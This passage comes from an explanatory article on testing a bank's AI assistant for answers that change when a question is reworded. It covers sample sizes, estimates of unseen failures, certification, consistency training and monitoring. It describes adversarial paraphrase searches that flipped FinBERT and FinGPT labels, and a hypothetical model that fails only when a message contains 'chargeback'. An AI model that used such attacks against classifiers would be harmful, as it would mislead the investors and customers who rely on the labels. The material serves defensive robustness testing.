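Both assistants pass every test, although g is wrong about everything else. Adding more phrasings to T doesn't help, because someone can define a new g that passes those too. To rule out g, the bank has to assume what the test was supposed to establish about how the assistant treats untested wordings, for example that similar wordings get the same answer.

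Some real systems resemble g. An application that stores and reuses answers, like the banking system described on InfoQ, will repeat an approved answer to a tested question but generate a new one for other wordings. An assistant could also answer incorrectly only when a message contains the word "chargeback", and variants without that word would not reveal the problem.

How much the gap matters depends on how many people use the assistant and how serious a mistake would be. A phrasing that one customer in 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000 queries, but about 100 of a million customers will type it. A bank can accept missing such a phrasing in questions about branch opening times, but it needs more than a random sample for the questions on its zero-tolerance list.

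### Why 4,000 variants are not 4,000 separate tests

Variants of the same question tend to pass or fail together. They usually depend on the same clause in the bank's documents, so the model's confidence about that clause, whether high or low, affects all of them. The tester also compares them all with the same answer to the seed question, so if that answer is odd, every variant can count as a flip.

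Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number of variants of each, and *r* is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same question, the tests are worth:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The denominator comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *m* independent results divides the variance by *m*, but correlation between the results multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 200 questions, 20 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the bank's 4,000 tests estimate the average flip rate only as precisely as 4,000/10.5, or about 381, independent tests would.

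More variants of the same questions would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of variants, 200 questions at this correlation can't be worth more than 200/0.5, or 400, independent tests. Spreading the same 4,000 tests over more questions is much more effective:

| Questions | Variants of each | Total tests | Equivalent independent tests (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 381 |
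| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 727 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 2,667 |

The bank still needs many variants of any question where a single bad wording would matter, because two variants are unlikely to include that wording. It therefore makes sense to run a broad test with few variants per question to estimate the average, and a deep test with many variants per question on the zero-tolerance list.

An experiment with FinBERT shows that results for paraphrases of the same sentence are dependent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, generated up to 40 paraphrases of each of 185 financial sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly. With four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, at least one changed the label for about 11% of the sentences. If every paraphrase had the same independent chance of changing the label, 25 paraphrases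 would have changed it for about 52%. The actual figure was 31%, rising only to 39% with all the paraphrases. Some sentences' labels were evidently easier to change than others, so later paraphrases often gave the same result as the first few.

Dependence also weakens the conclusion a bank can draw from a perfect result. If *N* independent tests produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This limit is 0.07% for 4,000 tests and 0.8% for 381. The bank can't estimate *r* from a test without flips, so it has to take *r* from an earlier one. It is safer to count each question as one trial. If none of 200 randomly chosen questions flips under any of its 20 variants, the bank can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of such questions would flip under a set of variants made in the same way.

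### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A test can also help estimate how many kinds of failure it missed. The method is to count the kinds that occurred exactly once. If *f*₁ is this number and *N* is the number of random draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw will show a new kind is:

f₁ / N

I. J. Good and Alan Turing discovered the Good–Turing formula while working as codebreakers during the Second World War (*The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula*, Snapshots of modern mathematics from Oberwolfach).

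Suppose a bank tests 2,000 randomly chosen customer queries, finds 30 failures and sorts them by cause. Fifteen come from miscounting business days, eight from retrieving the terms of the wrong product, and four from confusing debit cards with credit cards. The other three each have a cause that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another randomly chosen query fails from a cause not yet seen is the number of causes that appeared once divided by the number of queries, which is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

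The formula comes from treating each of the 2,000 queries in turn as if it were the latest. That query would have revealed a new kind of failure only if it failed for a reason that no other query did. Three queries did. At that rate, if the assistant receives 100,000 queries a month, about 150 will fail in ways the test never found, out of about 1,500 failures in total. The figure of 150 is rough because it depends on only three cases.

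*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the formula to fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The idea came from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme counted each different path that inputs took through a program's code as a species.

In one example, a fuzzing tool ran for a week on software that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path had risen from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. The tool found no crashes. Because Böhme counted any crash as a new kind of result, the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next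 input would crash the program. A tester can use this estimate to decide whether further testing is worthwhile.

The estimate applies only to the population the draws came from. Böhme points out that the fuzzing results cover only the inputs that the tool can generate. The tool also bases new inputs on earlier ones that did something interesting, so the draws aren't fully random. In a related calculation, Böhme predicted from the first ten minutes of testing that the tool would have run 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

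A bank that uses a language model to write its variants has the same problem. The formula then estimates the chance that the language model's next variant will reveal a new kind of failure, but customers may write quite differently. Using several variants of each question can also make the estimate too low. If an unusual failure affects five variants of one question, the tester counts five cases instead of one, and the failure no longer contributes to *f*₁. It is better to draw one wording per question for this calculation. The tester should also decide in advance how finely to divide the causes, since merging rare causes into an "other" category would lower *f*₁ without making the assistant safer.

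### Searching for the worst wording

Random paraphrasing is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one phrasing in 10,000 changes the answer, a set of 20 random variants has only a 0.2% chance of including one. A directed search uses information about the model to choose wordings that are more likely to change its output. Brom and Weigang used such a search to look for the most damaging typo in each request.

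In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to search for paraphrases that would mislead FinBERT and FinGPT, another financial sentiment model. The paraphrases changed the models' predictions for a substantial share of the sentences in three public datasets. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026. According to tommijohnsen's review of that version, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, accuracy on one dataset fell from 97.2% to 71.0% for FinBERT and from 99.2% to 78.5% for FinGPT. FinBERT's developers had trained it on the same dataset, so their own test scores would not have revealed the drop.

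Some of the failures came from single words. FinBERT labeled a loss that "narrowed" as positive, but could label it negative if the loss "fell". A forecast that sales would be between two amounts could change from neutral to negative if it said sales would "fall between" them. FinGPT's errors were usually milder because it mostly changed positive labels to neutral. Over a fifth of FinBERT's changes on the first dataset were from positive to negative. An investor who trades on these labels might miss an opportunity if a positive label becomes neutral, but might bet in the wrong direction if it becomes negative.

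According to tommijohnsen, the search changed FinBERT's label on 30% of the sentences after trying only the three most promising of 25 paraphrases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, who generated their paraphrases with the same method but chose at random from a similar pool, needed 25 paraphrases per sentence to reach 31%. The two studies used different samples and filters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a directed search can find as many failures with about an eighth of the tests.

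The review also presents the attack as available to anyone with access to GPT-4o, which seems overstated. Leippold and Turetken call their method "white-box", meaning it uses information from inside the target model. Anyone can get this information for FinBERT by downloading the model, but outsiders usually can't get it for a bank's private classifier. The bank can, so such searches are more practical as an internal test.

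The highest reported figure is the 93.4% success rate of the search in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was run on financial models such as FinBERT. Like the rate from Brom and Weigang's search for typos, it overstates how often ordinary rewordings would change a model's output. It also can't be compared directly with the 30% from a shorter search.

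Directed search also magnifies the effect of mistakes about equivalence. Suppose that 2% of paraphrases accidentally change a sentence's sentiment and the checks miss them. In a random test, they would add at most 2 percentage points to the flip rate. But if a search considers 25 paraphrases of each sentence and reports any that changes the label, about 40% of sentences will have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.98²⁵), and even a perfect classifier would appear to fail on them. A person should therefore read every failure that a search finds before the bank counts it.

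FinBERT is far smaller than the models that now answer customers' questions, so these percentages don't apply to them. A bank can still learn from the results that a low flip rate on random paraphrases doesn't rule out damaging wordings for many questions, and that searching for those wordings is more efficient than sampling paraphrases at random.

### Which questions are close to flipping

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also developed a theory of when a paraphrase can change a classifier's label. It involves the classifier and an embedding model that measures how similar a paraphrase is to the original. A damaging paraphrase barely moves the sentence in the embedding model but moves it a long way in the classifier.

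Three quantities determine the result for a sentence *x*. The margin, γ(x), is how far the classifier's internal representation of the sentence is from the boundary where the label changes. The budget, η, is the largest change the embedding model allows before it no longer treats the paraphrase as similar. The sensitivity, Σ(x), is the square of how far the classifier's representation can move towards the boundary per unit of budget. The theory predicts that a flip is possible if:

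η√Σ(x) > γ(x)

For example, with a budget of 0.3 and a margin of 0.6, a sentence with √Σ = 3 can flip because its representation can move 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is more than the margin. If √Σ = 1, the representation can move only 0.3, so the sentence can't flip.

The formula assumes that small changes have proportional effects, which becomes inaccurate as the changes grow. At the largest budget, it predicted that 97% of the sentences could flip, but the paraphrases flipped 39%. Part of this gap comes from the formula and part from the limited number of paraphrases. The ratio γ/√Σ still ranked sentences well. In 91% of comparisons between a sentence that flipped within a typical budget and one that didn't, it ranked the one that flipped as more vulnerable.

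A bank that runs its own classifier could use such a ranking to decide which questions need the most variants and expert attention. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the internal quantities the formula needs, but it could look for questions whose answers vary between identical runs, since these are probably close to a boundary too.

### Guarantees for a defined set of edits

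Certified robustness replaces sampling with a proof, called a certificate, that a classifier gives the same output for every version of a question *q* that a defined set of edits *E* can produce.

With a simple classifier, a tester can check every phrasing of a message without running each one. Suppose the classifier adds up points for each word and labels the message as a lost-card report if the total is above zero. The original message scores 2.0 and has ten places where the wording can vary, with five choices in each, including the original. The tester scores the four alternatives in each place, 40 in all, and finds that none lowers the total by more than 0.15. Changing all ten places can therefore lower the total by at most 1.5, to 0.5, so the classifier labels all 9.8 million phrasings as lost-card reports.

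The proof works because the points are simply added together. But in a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so certification software calculates a range guaranteed to contain the result at each stage of the network. These ranges tend to widen from one stage to the next. If the final range allows a different label, the certificate fails, even though the classifier may give the same label to every version.

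Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari encountered the same problem with FinBERT. Their stricter condition counts movement in any direction, including directions that don't lead to the boundary. It typically allowed for 5 to 11 times as much movement as could affect the label. The resulting upper limits on the share of vulnerable sentences soon reached 100%, and the researchers call them close to vacuous over most of the range. The limits also depend on the theory's approximation, so they are weaker than a strict proof.

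The researchers also worked out that a failed search could serve as a certificate only if every allowed change were close to a tested paraphrase. The number of paraphrases required grows exponentially with the number of independent ways a sentence can vary, which was 32 in one of their experiments. With paraphrases spaced at a quarter of the budget, a certificate for half the budget would need at least 3³², or about 1.9 quadrillion, paraphrases per sentence, and they had at most 40. Because a failed search shows only that the tested candidates didn't change the label, they recommend reporting it together with the procedure that produced it.

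Even a strict certificate covers only the edits on its list, so a proof about synonyms doesn't apply when a customer reorders the sentence or adds a story about a holiday. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, and someone still has to check that every listed edit preserves the right answer. Certificates suit an intent classifier much better than a chat model, because a proof about written answers would first need an exact definition of when two paragraphs have the same substance.

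A bank can sometimes get a guarantee more easily through the design of its system. If the software converts every message to lower case before the classifier receives it, capitalization can't affect the classification. The fixed answers suggested earlier for zero-tolerance questions work in a similar way.

### Training on the variants

When a test finds flips, one remedy is to train the model on several wordings of each question. This can help, but it also changes what later tests on those wordings can show.

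*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model to answer consistently. For each example, the method takes the answer the model gives to most versions of the prompt and trains the model to give that answer to all of them, so training doesn't require the correct answers. Across 11 datasets, the chance that two versions of the same prompt got the same answer rose from 67% to 78% on average. F1, the accuracy measure described earlier, rose by about 9 points.

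This training can reinforce a wrong majority answer. If an assistant quotes a nonexistent charge in three of five wordings, it would learn to quote the charge in all five. On a dataset about word meanings, where the model did badly from the start, agreement rose from 85% to 87%, which a bank measuring only flips would have recorded as an improvement, but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Hejabi and colleagues also tested whether the benefits extended to prompt formats the model hadn't seen in training. On four datasets, they trained on some formats and tested on five others, and both accuracy and agreement generally improved. On one dataset, results fell slightly with ten training formats and then improved with 15. But that dataset has only 15 formats, so the last model had trained on the five test formats. The researchers note that they varied only prompt templates. They didn't test typos, deliberate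 attacks or open-ended answers, which are a large part of a bank's concerns.

Sadrieh compared several training methods. Two of them add an explicit goal of consistency, one for the model's outputs and one for its internal representations. Both worked on data like the training data but didn't carry over to other test data. Simply training on more phrasings raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation on individual examples.

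Part of the problem was that, for 57% of the model's adjustable values, at least two phrasings required opposite changes. Averaging those changes cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. Sadrieh developed two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update. They nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy, but only when training adjusted all of the model's values. Hejabi and colleagues used a different method and different data, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a bank should test whether its own repair works on new questions before relying on it.

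A repaired model will usually pass the variants that guided the repair, even if it has learned little about other wordings. The same applies when the bank rewrites its fixed instructions instead of training the model. Choosing the best of many versions creates a further bias. Suppose a bank writes 20 versions of its instructions, all with a true flip rate of 4%, and tests each on 500 independent queries. The best version will show a flip rate of about 2.4% by chance alone.

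The remedy is to hold some variants out of training, rewriting and choosing between versions. They should come from different seed questions, because a new paraphrase of a repaired question may be nearly identical to one the model has already seen. Some should also come from a different source, such as customers' messages instead of a language model. Each time the bank changes the assistant in response to the held-out results, those variants become part of the repair and the bank needs new ones.

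### When results expire

A test result applies to one version of an application. Changing the model, its settings, the fixed instructions, the documents or the software that screens messages can introduce new flips. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, for example, lowering one model's reasoning effort sharply reduced its score on some tasks. A bank that made the same change to save money would have to test its assistant again.

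Changes to documents are easier to overlook. If the bank adds a page about a new credit card, some questions about debit cards may start to retrieve it. The assistant's model, its instructions and the page with the right answer have not changed, but customers who write "card" without saying which kind may now get the wrong terms.

Customers' language also changes. *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (2025) found that shifts in financial language were associated with larger errors in models that predict markets. The study concerns market prediction, but a bank's customers also adopt new terms when a new payment app, type of fraud or government scheme appears, and a test set written earlier won't contain them.

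A bank benefits from running a small, fixed set of questions every day and the full test after any planned change. The daily run can reveal unannounced changes, such as an update by the model's supplier. Because the questions stay the same, the bank can compare each answer with the previous day's, after allowing for random variation. But a fixed set is only good for detecting change, since once staff have spent months fixing whatever it reveals, a perfect score is little evidence of how the model handles other questions.

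### If all testing is finite

A reasonable objection is that these arguments would count against any finite testing. Böhme quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence. Engineers don't test bridges under every possible load, and regulators approve medicines after trials on a few thousand people. If society accepts these tests, it seems unfair to demand more from a chatbot.

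Engineers can generalise from a few tests because they understand how structures behave. For example, a sound beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. No comparable rule applies to wording. An assistant that understands a badly misspelled question may still fail on one with perfect spelling, and GPT-4o changed a correct answer to a wrong one when researchers added some spaces. A bank shouldn't wait for proof about every phrasing, but without such a rule its testers have to rely on random sampling, which supports claims about average use.

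Testing a language model on a finite set of variants is like running a clinical trial. A trial estimates a drug's effect on patients like those who took part, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval because some are too rare to appear in the trial. Similarly, a bank can test a model on held-out variants before release, then test it on new customer queries and monitor it afterwards.

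Fresh customer queries come from the right population, while generated ones may not. Each week, the bank could draw a few hundred at random, remove personal details and have experts check the answers. This measures how often customers get wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether the wording caused the errors, because each customer asked in only one way. To test for that, the bank can write one or two variants of each query and run them alongside repeats of the original. Rare, high-stakes questions need a separate sample, as they did in the original test set.

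The bank can then report, for example, that rewording changed the substance of 2% of answers in a random sample of 1,000 queries from March, after allowing for random variation, and that a search of 500 wordings of each question on the zero-tolerance list found no material flips. It should also give the version of the application and the date. A manager can judge from this whether the assistant is good enough for a particular use much more easily than from a statement that it "passed robustness testing".

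Monitoring covers far more queries than testing. A phrasing that one customer in 100,000 uses will probably never appear in a test, but it will turn up about ten times in a million live queries. The failures can still be hard to notice. Complaints may reveal some of them but will miss some of the most harmful, because a customer who wrongly believes it is too late to make a stolen-card claim may give up without complaining.

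For this reason, the bank could also automatically reword a sample of live queries and compare the answers to the original and reworded versions, as in a metamorphic test. If the answers differ in substance on a zero-tolerance question, the system could pass the conversation to staff before the customer sees either one. This roughly doubles the cost of each query it checks, but it tests the wording that a customer actually used.
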